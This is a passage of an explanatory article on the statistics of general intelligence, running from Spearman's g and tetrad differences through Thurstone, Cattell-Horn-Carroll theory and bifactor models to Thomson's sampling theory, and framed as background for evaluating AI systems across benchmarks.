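# One general score or many separate ones: from Spearman's g to domain-specific tests of AI systems

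## Test scores, correlations and Spearman's general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this tendency to a single *general factor*, later known as *g*, and psychologists have argued ever since about how much of a person's ability one number can capture. Researchers who evaluate AI systems now face the same argument. A *language model* is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions, write software or work through a proof. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare such systems. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, law, medicine and many other subjects, so a new model has many scores, but most readers would like just one. A single score loses little if the models that lead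 on one benchmark also lead on the rest. Otherwise, it leaves out what a hospital or a software firm most needs to know before choosing a model. The statistical methods for finding out whether the same models lead across benchmarks go back to Spearman's work with schoolchildren.

### From a table of scores to a factor

A *score matrix* is a table with one row per person (or per model) and one column per test. A *correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely the scores in two columns vary together. To compute it, we multiply each person's differences from the average on the two tests and add up the products. We then add up the squared differences for each test separately, multiply the two totals, and divide the first sum by the square root of the result. The value of *r* lies between −1 and 1. At 1, the two sets of scores fall on a single rising line, and at 0, a straight line is no help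 in predicting one set from the other.

The *variance* of a test is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, which measures how spread out the scores are. Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the *variance explained*. If two tests correlate at 0.6, differences on one account for 36% of the variance on the other, although "explained" here does not imply causation.

When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports an example in which 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively. Such a pattern is a reason to look for a *factor*, an unobserved variable inferred from the correlations. A test's *loading* is the strength of its relation to the factor. When there is only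 one factor, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, so its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.

*Principal components* and *common factors* are different, though they look similar and people often use the terms interchangeably. A component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible. That total includes both the variance the tests share and the variance unique to each test, including measurement error. A common factor covers only the shared variance. The first component therefore overstates how much variance g accounts for, as Major (2010) points out in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*. In a survey of published work that Major cites, 27 of 55 exploratory analyses of ability tests used the first component as g.

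Analysts use a separate *retention rule* to decide how many factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test contributes (an eigenvalue above 1). Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than the matching component in random data with the same number of rows and columns.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Most psychologists who had looked for such correlations before Spearman had found little. At Columbia University, Wissler compared students' laboratory tests with their marks and got an average correlation of 0.06. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed the testing conditions. The Columbia students had taken twenty-two tests in forty-five minutes, while the examiner also recorded their eye colour and ear shape. Spearman preferred to test a few simple things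 carefully.

Spearman examined 123 people by his own count, but he based most of his argument on two groups. The first was the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, a hundred yards from his house. He tested each child there alone, asking which of two tones was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. He narrowed the difference until the child got only about eight answers in ten right, and used that difference as the child's score. To measure intelligence, he relied on people's opinions. He obtained a ranking of the children for cleverness at school, and had the two oldest children each rank their companions for "sharpness and common sense out of school".

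The second group came from a preparatory school for Harrow that had examination results Spearman could use. He gave 33 boys the pitch test and compared their results with their ranks in classics, French, English (which covered all lessons taught in English, including history and geography) and mathematics. Twenty-two of the boys took music lessons, and he also had a ranking of their musical ability. The correlations, adjusted for age but not for measurement error, were as follows.

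| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between a boy's place in classics and his ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Spearman was more struck by their order, which he called the hierarchy. The numbers almost always fall or stay level down each column and along each row. Classics has the highest correlations with everything else and music the lowest, and the ranking of the subjects hardly depends on which one they are compared with.

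Spearman's chief correlation among 22 boys is unlikely to be due to chance, but a group that small leaves the size of each correlation very uncertain. He thought that chance would not produce the chief correlation in "millions upon millions" of trials, whereas a modern test gives odds nearer one in two thousand for a correlation of 0.68 in a group of that size. The usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.66 between classics and pitch runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.85.

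Much of the paper concerns corrections, and Spearman's boldest conclusion depends on them. Older boys rank higher in a school partly because they are older, so he replaced each boy's class rank with the difference between that rank and his rank by age. In another group, of village children, those who heard pitch better tended to get lower ratings for brightness from their schoolmaster, a correlation of −0.25. But the older children heard pitch better, and the schoolmaster had rated the younger ones brighter. When Spearman held age constant and allowed for error, the correlation became +0.41. He thought the group too small to prove anything except the danger of uncorrected results. Practice also affected hearing. Boys with music lessons could hear much finer differences than the others, so the table leaves out the eleven boys who had no lessons.

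The correction with the longest afterlife concerns measurement error. A careless or unlucky measurement adds noise to a score, and noise drags correlations towards zero. Spearman proposed to undo the damage by dividing:

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The *reliability* of a measure is the correlation between two independent attempts at measuring the same thing. Spearman's formula estimates the true correlation between two things by dividing their measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. To show that the formula works, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the formula gives 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.00, which is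 correct because both people aimed at the same bands.

Spearman then applied the same reasoning to the village children. On average, the intelligence rankings correlated at 0.38 with the three sensory tests and at 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests correlated at 0.25 with one another. Correcting the 0.38 gave 1.01. A second method gave 1.04 when he pooled all three rankings and all three senses, and 0.96 when he pooled them two at a time. He took the average, 1.00, and concluded that whatever the three senses had in common was the same thing that the intelligence rankings had in common.

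The formula is sound, but its results are only as accurate as the reliabilities put into it. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so a value of 1.01 must include some error, and a sample of 24 children is too small to distinguish a perfect correlation from a high one. The problem is clearer at the preparatory school, where Spearman had only one pitch score per boy and so no reliability for it. He openly guessed a value of 0.64, borrowed from the agreement between the two village children who had ranked their friends for common sense. Correcting with this figure raised the correlation between pitch and overall school place from 0.68 to 0.87.

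From this he concluded that "all branches of intellectual activity have in common one fundamental function ...", but he declined to guess at its psychological nature. He also estimated how strongly each activity correlated with this general intelligence: 0.99 for classics, 0.92 for French, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for telling weights apart. Squaring the last two figures shows that general intelligence accounted for about half of the differences in music and about a fifth of those in telling weights apart.

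### The two-factor theory in numbers

The theory that grew out of these results divides every test score into two parts. One part depends on g, which has a single value for each person across all the tests. The other depends on a specific factor, *s*, which belongs to that test alone and has nothing to do with g or with any other test's specific factor. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, wrote it as an equation:

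score on a test = (loading × g) + (specific weight × s)

When scores are standardized, the squares of the two weights add up to 1. If a test has a loading of 0.9 on g, then g accounts for 81% of its variance, and the specific part, which includes measurement error, accounts for the other 19%.

Suppose four tests have g loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The specific parts are unrelated to one another, so any two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The full set of correlations is shown below.

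| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.72 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The correlations again show Spearman's hierarchy, falling along every row and column, but they also follow a much stricter pattern. The correlation of tests 1 and 3 multiplied by that of tests 2 and 4 is 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024. The correlation of tests 1 and 4 multiplied by that of tests 2 and 3 is 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024. The difference between two such products is called a *tetrad difference*, and here it is exactly zero. The remaining pairing, tests 1 and 2 with tests 3 and 4, also gives 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024. All three products are equal because each contains all four loadings once, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6.

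Nobody can observe the loadings, but they can be calculated from the correlations. The square of test 1's loading equals the product of its correlations with tests 2 and 3, divided by the correlation between tests 2 and 3. This gives 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so test 1's loading is 0.9.

Spearman valued the tetrads because they did not have to vanish. A one-factor theory must reproduce the six correlations among four tests with only four loadings, and the 45 correlations among ten tests with only ten. Correlations measured on real people need not fit so few adjustable quantities, so the theory passes a meaningful test if the tetrads vanish throughout a large table. Spearman also relied on a theorem, which he proved in his appendix, that the scores can be divided into one general part and independent specific parts if and only if all the tetrads vanish.

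If two tests share something besides g, some tetrads are no longer zero. Suppose tests 1 and 2 are both vocabulary tests, which raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.80. Then 0.80 × 0.42 = 0.336, which no longer equals 0.3024. The tetrad that leaves out the inflated correlation is still zero, which identifies the pair responsible.

Tetrad differences calculated from real data are never exactly zero. In the table for the 22 boys, the correlation of classics with pitch times that of French with music is 0.66 × 0.57 = 0.376, and the correlation of classics with music times that of French with pitch is 0.63 × 0.65 = 0.410. With so few boys, the difference of −0.03 is far too small to distinguish from sampling error, so it fits the theory but doesn't support it much. Spearman conceded that for years the allowance for such error was "left for anybody to estimate as high or as low as he pleased",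 but he had a formula for it by 1927.

Tests that resemble each other posed a more serious problem. Crossing out every letter *a* on a page and crossing out every letter *e* share far more than g, and so do Latin grammar and Latin translation. Spearman answered that the theory covers only tests that are "quite different", but he defined tests as quite different as long as the tetrad equation holds. Taken literally, this definition makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever the equation fails, the tests count as too alike. In practice, however, he looked for the overlaps and accepted that some were broad enough to need their own name, *group factors*, which later psychologists emphasized much more.

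A table of vanishing tetrads shows that one variable, g, is enough to describe the correlations, but it doesn't establish what g is. The claim that a single real capacity in the mind produces the correlations, which can be called *causal g*, goes further. Spearman's rivals proposed other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. Spearman himself wrote that g was "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude".

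The four invented tests also show what difference it makes to use a component. The common factor accounts for the average of the squared loadings, which is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36) ÷ 4, or 57.5% of the variance. The first principal component of the same table accounts for about 67%. Its loadings are 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73 in place of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the distortion is worst for the test that has least to do with g. A reader who meets a large percentage for a general factor should find out first which of the two methods produced it. (The Kaiser rule gets the number of factors right in this case. The first component has an eigenvalue of 2.69, and none of the others reaches 0.65.)

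### Does it matter which tests go in?

If the theory is right, the content of a test hardly matters for measuring a person's g. Any test, even a "ridiculous" stunt, will do as well as any other that correlates equally highly with g. Spearman called this the "indifference of the indicator". He thought it also explained why a collection of miscellaneous puzzles, such as the one Alfred Binet had put together in France, worked so well. When scores from many different tests are added up, the parts specific to each test tend to cancel while the general part accumulates.

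The arithmetic supports him, as long as the specific parts are independent. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If each test has a loading of 0.6, the sum of four tests correlates with g at 0.83, the sum of ten at 0.92 and the sum of twenty at 0.96. Two quite different sets of twenty mediocre tests would therefore rank people in nearly the same order, so almost any varied set of tests should measure the same g.

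Modern evidence on people supports this fairly well. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, estimate that g accounts for about 40% of the total variance when people with a wide range of ability take a diverse set of tests. They draw on the psychologist John Carroll, who re-analysed the correlations from more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found a general component in every one, including studies by researchers who had reported none. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60%. Outside the Western countries where most of this research took place, Warne and Burningham found a first factor that accounted for almost half of the variance on average, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Because so many studies use components, the lower end of these figures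 is safer to remember. Even at the upper end, g does not account for 40% or more of the differences between people on a battery of tests.

A similar percentage in every dataset does not prove that g is the same each time. Testing that requires giving the same people several batteries. In *Still just 1 g*, Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008) analysed data from 500 Dutch seamen who had taken five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The g factors from the different batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, with one exception. The g from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four tasks, all pattern-completion puzzles, correlated with another battery's g at only 0.77. In *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?*, Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) found three correlations above 0.95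 and two others of 0.89 and 0.92.

Four pattern puzzles all draw on a specific skill at pattern puzzles, so adding up their scores amplifies that skill along with g. Small batteries also measure g poorly. Major drew random sets of two, four and eight tests from a large study of twins and concluded that the general factors of small sets were not accurate enough for theoretical research, especially when the analyst used principal components. An earlier study that Major describes inserted 17 tests one at a time into six different batteries of eight. The 17 tests' loadings in one battery correlated with their loadings in another at between 0.52 and 0.94, with a median of 0.85. Spearman's principle that the choice of tests doesn't matter therefore holds for large, varied batteries, in large part because they are varied.

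The way people build tests also makes the evidence look tidier than it otherwise might. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, reports that an archive of hundreds of correlation matrices from intelligence tests contains many low, zero and even negative correlations, and suggests that test makers might remove the items responsible. Spearman complained of a similar practice in 1927, when he wrote that test makers tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with the rest. He compared this to picking the poor grain out of a sample of wheat before showing it to a buyer. Such selection partly produces the positive manifold in commercial intelligence tests, but it cannot explain the correlation between Greek and pitch, because nobody had chosen those measures for their agreement.

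### A fact about populations

Every quantity so far comes from comparing rows of the score matrix, so neither a correlation nor g can be computed from a single row. If g accounts for 40% of the variance in a group, that figure describes how people in the group differ from one another. It does not mean that 40% of any one person's ability is general. A person's g score is a position relative to the others in the table.

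So g does not measure how much anyone can do. If every person in the table scored twenty points higher on every test, the correlations would not change. Something similar happened in the mid-twentieth century when, as Deary and colleagues recount, average scores on intelligence tests rose across generations, while the tests still ranked people within each generation as dependably as before.

The strength of g also depends on who takes the tests. Spearman reproduced results from Abelson, who had given the same twelve tests to a group of ordinary children and to 22 children whom he classed as mentally defective. After correction for error, the average correlation was 0.47 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. The second group is small, and several of its corrected values reach 1.0, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But Spearman found the same pattern in other comparisons, such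 as between older and younger pupils, and concluded that correlations are, as a rule, weaker in groups with more g.

The pattern between people also does not carry over to day-to-day changes within one person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* followed healthy younger adults over many days. A participant who did better than usual on one task on a given day was not predictably better at the others that day. The pattern differed from participant to participant, and the general factor was weaker within persons than between them.

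A group can therefore show a strong g even if its members can each do almost nothing. If those who do slightly better on one test also do slightly better on the rest, the correlations will be high and one factor will account for most of the variance. Conversely, people who can all do nearly everything, and who differ only in which rare item each of them misses, may show no general factor.

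## Group factors and the hierarchy of abilities

Spearman had reluctantly accepted the existence of group factors, which are shared by some tests but not all, and they turned out to be common. The English psychologist Cyril Burt found pairs of tests whose correlations were too high for g alone to explain, and other researchers kept finding more. Spearman's supporters treated these overlaps as a nuisance, but L. L. Thurstone, an engineer turned psychologist at the University of Chicago, made them the subject of his research.

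### How many factors does a table need?

Spearman had asked whether one factor could account for a table of correlations. In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), Thurstone asked how many factors were needed. In his short autobiography, *L. L. Thurstone*, he recalls that he later found the link with Spearman's work when he wrote down the tetrad equation and realized that it was a determinant, a number computed from a square block of numbers. A tetrad difference is the determinant of a two-by-two block of the correlation table. If all of these are zero, one factor is enough. If some are not, but all the three-by-three determinants are zero, two factors are enough, and so on. In practice, analysts stop adding factors when the leftover correlations are small enough to be due to chance.

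Thurstone (1934) argued in *The Vectors of Mind* that a failed tetrad shows that the tests have more than one common factor, one of which may still be general intelligence. He therefore rejected both the view of those who believed in g, who blamed the tests when a tetrad failed, and the view of those who didn't, who thought the failure refuted g. Tests that satisfy the tetrad equation don't identify g either. One can put together several batteries that each satisfy the equation, then take a few tests from each and find that the mixture fails. Each battery had its own single common factor, and the tetrads give no reason to call one of these factors g rather than another.

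William Brown used twenty tests to support Spearman's theory, and a colleague worked out all roughly fifteen thousand tetrad differences. Thurstone found that two factors were needed to explain the correlations between the tests, which fell into two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown took the perceptual cluster to represent g and attributed the rest to a special verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster g and treat perception as the special ability.

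In the spring of 1934 Thurstone gave fifty-seven tests of his own to 240 volunteers and analysed the 1,596 correlations between the tests. His 1938 monograph on the results, *Primary Mental Abilities*, names seven abilities with some confidence: understanding words, producing words quickly, handling numbers, visualizing objects in space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. The abilities looked independent of one another partly because Thurstone chose to publish uncorrelated factors. He already had methods that allowed factors to correlate, but Edward Thorndike and others he respected warned him that psychologists would find correlated factors "completely unacceptable", so he went against his own convictions to avoid controversy.

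In *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses*, Holzinger and Harman (1938) reanalyzed Thurstone's correlations with a method that starts from a general factor and then identifies groups of tests. Their group factors closely matched Thurstone's descriptions, so the two analyses agreed about which tests belonged together, although only Holzinger and Harman's had a general factor.

### Rotation, and a large first component that misleads

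Thurstone pictured each test as an arrow from the centre of a sphere. If we ignore measurement error, the correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the arrows of highly correlated tests point in nearly the same direction. The factors are the axes we measure the arrows against. Turning the axes, called *rotation*, changes the loadings but not the correlations, so the analyst has to choose where to put the axes.

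Suppose there are four tests, two of vocabulary and two of mentally rotating shapes. Tests in the same pair correlate at 0.9, and tests from different pairs correlate at 0.5. The first principal component weights all four tests equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation table, 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9. The second component contrasts one pair with the other, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9. The last two components capture the small differences between tests within a pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

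The first component accounts for 2.9 ÷ 4, or 72.5%, of the variance. The Kaiser rule keeps only this component because the second eigenvalue, 0.9, is less than 1. Parallel analysis does the same, since the second eigenvalue of random data with four columns is usually slightly above 1. Yet the tests form two groups, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.5 between them. A single factor that loads equally on all four tests at best predicts a correlation of 0.63 for every pair. The correlations also fail Spearman's own check for a single factor, which requires the product of the two within-group correlations (0.81) to equal the product of two between-group correlations (0.25).

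If the scores are normally distributed, nearly a third of people will be above average on one pair and below average on the other. A large first component therefore does not show that there is only one ability. The 72.5% here is well above the 40 to 60% that g reaches in human data.

The number of factors kept under the Kaiser rule also depends on how many tests of each kind there are. Adding a third vocabulary test and a third shape test with the same correlations raises the second eigenvalue to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.3. The rule now keeps two factors, although the people and their abilities have not changed.

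Rotation can be seen in the same four tests. All three descriptions below reproduce the correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 exactly.

| Description | Loadings of the vocabulary tests | Loadings of the shape tests |
|---|---|---|
| One large factor and a contrast | 0.84 and 0.45 | 0.84 and −0.45 |
| Two uncorrelated abilities | 0.91 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.91 |
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.56 | 0.95 and 0 | 0 and 0.95 |

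In the first row, two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.84² + 0.45² ≈ 0.9, and a vocabulary test correlates with a shape test at 0.84² − 0.45² ≈ 0.5. Rotating the first row's axes by 45 degrees gives the second row. The data rule out a single factor, but they can't be used to determine which of the three two-factor descriptions is correct.

Thurstone compared the choice to describing a moving particle with one arrow or with separate components along the x, y and z axes. But he thought some choices were more useful than others. He preferred what he called *simple structure*, in which each test has loadings near zero on most of the factors, as in the last row. He argued that the clusters stay in place when the axes rotate, so factors that run through the clusters are more likely to reappear in the next study. That is a reasonable scientific preference, but the correlations alone do not require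 it. Someone who wants the best single summary of the four tests can reasonably prefer the first row.

### A general factor above the group factors

When factors are allowed to correlate, an analyst can look for second-order factors in the table of their correlations. Thurstone (1944) set out the method in *Second-Order Factors*. In his autobiography, he conceded that one of the second-order factors from his ability tests "seems to agree very well with Spearman's general intellective factor *g*." He complained that critics seized on this concession and ignored the first-order abilities.

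He showed how such a factor can arise by analysing shapes instead of people. He drew thirty-two trapezoids, each defined by four lengths, and took sixteen measurements of each. Factor analysis of the measurements recovered the four lengths. The correlations between these lengths ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, and a single second-order factor, size, accounted for them, because big trapezoids tend to be big in every direction.

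The size factor came from how Thurstone chose the figures. If he had drawn the four lengths at random, there would have been no size factor, but it would have appeared if he had then added copies of every figure at two and three times the area. He concluded that a second-order factor may just reflect how the subjects were chosen, and that it deserves a deeper explanation only if it keeps appearing in groups chosen in different ways.

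Group factors warrant the same suspicion. If an unusually good examiner gives some of the tests to some of the subjects, those tests may form a factor unrelated to their content. In one study, the tests shown on a projector shared a factor, and it was unclear whether that factor reflected a mental ability or motivation.

The number of group factors also matters. One factor can nearly always account for the correlations among three others, so a general factor can nearly always be found above two or three group factors. With four or more, the tetrads can test whether a single general factor accounts for the correlations. This is why Thurstone moved from boxes, with three dimensions, to trapezoids, with four lengths.

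### From two kinds of intelligence to three levels

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided g into two abilities in the early 1940s. *Fluid ability* is the capacity to work out unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule in a series of abstract patterns. *Crystallized ability* is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. The two correlate highly, and Cattell thought that people build crystallized ability by using fluid ability to learn. But fluid ability peaks at around 20 and then slowly declines, while crystallized ability holds steady or grows through much of adulthood. A single score can therefore stay level for years while one ability declines and the other grows.

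Cattell's student John Horn added further broad abilities, including visual and auditory ones, but refused to put a general factor above them. He argued that each battery yields a different g, and that tests correlate because it is hard to write a test that draws on only one ability. The Dutch seamen's g factors mostly agreed closely. This is evidence against his first claim, at least for large and varied batteries, but his point about ageing does not depend on that claim.

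In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll re-analyzed earlier studies and arranged the results in three levels, or *strata*. Around seventy narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits, form the lowest stratum. Eight broad abilities, including fluid and crystallized ability, form the second, and g is at the top. In the late 1990s, Kevin McGrew and others merged this scheme with Cattell and Horn's list to produce *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*. The theory now guides the design of many intelligence tests, and some AI researchers have used it to score language models. The number of broad abilities varies between versions, but ten form the usual core.

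| Broad ability | A typical task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern |
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallized ability) | Define a word |
| Short-term or working memory | Repeat a string of digits backwards |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Recall a story after a delay |
| Visual processing | Say how a shape would look if turned around |
| Auditory processing | Join separate speech sounds into a word |
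| Processing speed | Mark matching symbols against the clock |
| Reaction and decision speed | Press a button as soon as a light comes on |
| Quantitative knowledge | Solve a written mathematics problem |
| Reading and writing | Read a passage and answer questions about it |

The merger did not settle whether a general factor belongs at the top of the hierarchy. Carroll believed in g, Horn never did, and people who use the merged theory can include the general factor or leave it out.

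### Four models and the scores they support

The positions in this history correspond to four statistical models, each of which implies a different set of scores to report.

| Model | Why two tests correlate | Scores to report |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Both depend on g | One overall score |
| Correlated factors | They depend on the same ability, or on two abilities that correlate | One score for each ability |
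| Second-order | As above, and g accounts for the correlations between abilities | An overall score, and ability scores that partly repeat it |
| Bifactor | Both depend on g, and tests in the same group also share a factor unrelated to g | An overall score, and how far each group departs from what g predicts |

In a second-order model, g affects a test only through one of the abilities below it. In a *bifactor model*, g affects every test directly, and the group factors are uncorrelated with g and with one another. Many writers call these group factors *specific factors*, although each one covers several tests, unlike Spearman's *s*. A low spatial score therefore means that a person is poor at spatial tasks in the second-order model, but in the bifactor model it means that the person is worse at them than expected from their g. Someone with a very high g could get the same low score in the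 bifactor model and still do better than most people on every spatial test.

If we assume that g is equally related to both pairs of tests, the second-order and bifactor models are equivalent. Each test loads 0.71 on g and 0.63 on its group factor, so g accounts for 50% of the variance, the group factors account for 40%, and 10% is unique to the individual tests. From this table, an analyst could honestly report a general factor accounting for 72.5% of the variance by using the first component, 70% by using the large common factor in the rotation table, or 50% by using the second-order or bifactor model. The correlated-factors model fits just as well and has no general factor.

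With more tests, researchers can distinguish the second-order model from the bifactor model, because the second-order model requires the ratio of the g loading to the group-factor loading to be the same for every test in a group. The bifactor model drops this requirement, so it always fits at least as well. A slightly better fit is therefore weak evidence that it is the more accurate description.

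Finding several factors also does not guarantee several useful scores. Suppose that a verbal and a spatial score each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the difference between them is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5, so half of the variation in people's apparent strengths and weaknesses is noise. If the two scores correlated at only 0.5, the reliability of the difference would be 0.8. Thurstone wanted schools to describe children by "their mental profiles instead of the single intelligence quotient", and he published tests for this in 1938. But schools wanted to cover as many abilities as possible in one or two class periods, so he had to shorten the tests considerably, and shorter tests are usually less reliable.

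### Do separate abilities predict anything that g does not?

General scores predict school results well. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children from ability tests at age 11 to national examinations at 16. The general factor of the ability tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor of the examination results. The ability factor accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics results but only 18.1% in art and design, so the amount left for other abilities, effort or teaching to explain varies widely by subject.

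The best-known case that g alone is enough to predict job performance comes from the United States Air Force. In *Predicting Job Performance: Not Much More Than g*, Ree, Earles and Teachout (1994) compared enlistment test scores with performance on samples of real work in seven jobs. They used the first principal component of the test scores as g and the remaining components as specific abilities. Adding the specific abilities to g raised the correlation with performance by only about 0.02 on average.

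The four tests show how easily a small gain of this kind can be over-interpreted. If a job depends on spatial ability and on nothing else that the tests measure, and each shape test correlates with performance at 0.6, then each vocabulary test will correlate with performance at 0.33, purely because vocabulary and spatial ability are correlated. The sum of the two shape tests correlates with performance at 0.62, and the sum of all four tests at 0.55. An employer would therefore lose fairly little accuracy by using the overall score, even though general ability plays no direct part in the work. Predictive success is a good practical reason to use an overall score but poor evidence about what the job requires.

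The order of the analysis also matters. If g goes into the equation first, it gets the credit for everything it shares with the specific abilities. *General Mental Ability, Narrower Cognitive Abilities, and Job Performance* (Lang, Kersting and colleagues, 2010) instead divided the credit among the correlated predictors. By that method, g was credited with between 10.9% and 28.6% of the variance in job performance that the tests explained, and it was not consistently the most important predictor. This is compatible with the Air Force result, which concerns how much accuracy an employer gains by adding specific scores to a general one, rather than how to share out credit for a prediction that uses them all. The Air Force result is more useful for deciding whether to pay for extra tests.

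Specific abilities make more difference when everyone in the group has a high general score. In *Creativity and Technical Innovation*, Kell, Lubinski and colleagues (2013) traced 563 people who had scored in the top 0.5% on the SAT, the American college admission test, at age 13. More than thirty years later, their early mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance in whether they held patents or had published in various fields, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%. Selection had removed most of the differences in general ability from this group, and the outcomes depended as much on people's field as on their success in it. The gain from adding spatial ability would probably be smaller in an ordinary school or workplace.

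## Why tests correlate: one cause or many

An employer can use an overall score to predict job performance without knowing what produces the score. Analysts can calculate such a general factor, *statistical g*, from any battery whose tests all correlate positively. Psychologists who want to explain intelligence need to know whether *causal g*, a single real capacity, lies behind it. Statistical g could exist without causal g, just as a cost-of-living index can summarize thousands of prices and help economists make forecasts without causing those prices.

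The usual argument for causal g starts from statistical g:

1. Mental tests all correlate positively with one another.
2. A single general factor fits these correlations.
3. The best explanation of a good fit is a single cause.
4. So there probably is a single cause.

### Do the premises hold?

Nearly all mental tests correlate positively, partly because test makers have dropped tests that don't. To show how much such selection can matter, the statistician Cosma Shalizi made up random positive correlations between five imaginary tests in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). The best single factor accounted for 56% of the variance, and 68% after he dropped the test with the lowest loading. But this kind of selection can't explain Spearman's school results, so the first premise is reasonably safe.

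The second premise has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that there is a factor on which every test loads positively. This must be true, because any table of positive correlations has such a factor. The factor is often large too. In a thousand random tables for five tests, Shalizi found that it accounted for 47% of the variance on average, or 29% when he kept all the correlations below 0.5. So the roughly 40% that g accounts for in human data is not impressive in itself, although the comparison is rough because human batteries usually have more than five tests.

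The strong reading of g is that one factor reproduces the correlations between tests to within sampling error. Most large test batteries, including the widely used Wechsler intelligence scales, don't fit this model. Defenders of g therefore place it above the group factors, which represent broad abilities, and it has to account for the correlations between them.

The step from a good fit to a single cause is the weakest. Tests of physical fitness also correlate. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021), the blogger dynomight collected studies of such tests, including one of more than 600 Michigan college students. Among the men, most tests, such as hand grip and pull-ups, correlated positively and none correlated negatively. "Fitness" is a fair summary of results like these, but few people would conclude that one organ or substance produces them all. A factor analysis shows that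 the scores are what we would expect if g existed, but to establish causal g, one also has to rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same scores.

### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson described such a mechanism during the First World War. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice in place of mental abilities. A boy's score on a test was the total of a certain set of dice, and some of the dice counted towards more than one test. The correlation between two tests then depends on how many dice they share:

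*r* = number of shared dice ÷ √(dice in the first test × dice in the second test)

One of his tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice. 109 of the dice counted towards one test only. The other 36 were group factors, and none counted towards more than five tests. The correlations still formed Spearman's hierarchy. Thomson compared them with the correlations between ten tests that all shared the same 19 dice, and the two tables differed by 0.016 on average. He estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell them apart.

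He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and applied the criterion Spearman was using at the time. A value of 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor. The results were 1.04 on the ordinary version and 1.01 on a stricter one.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but said this didn't matter, since Spearman's criterion would still have wrongly indicated a general factor. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question". But Spearman had a point, because a carefully constructed counterexample shows that g is unproven without giving any reason to think that minds are built like the counterexample.

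### Random samples of many elements

Thomson soon published a better version in *On the Cause of Hierarchical Order among the Correlation Coefficients* (1919), which treated the hierarchy as a general problem in probability. Over the following decades he developed this into the *sampling theory*. According to the theory, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. He left open what the bonds were, but they could be inherited features of the brain, pieces of information or habits of thought.

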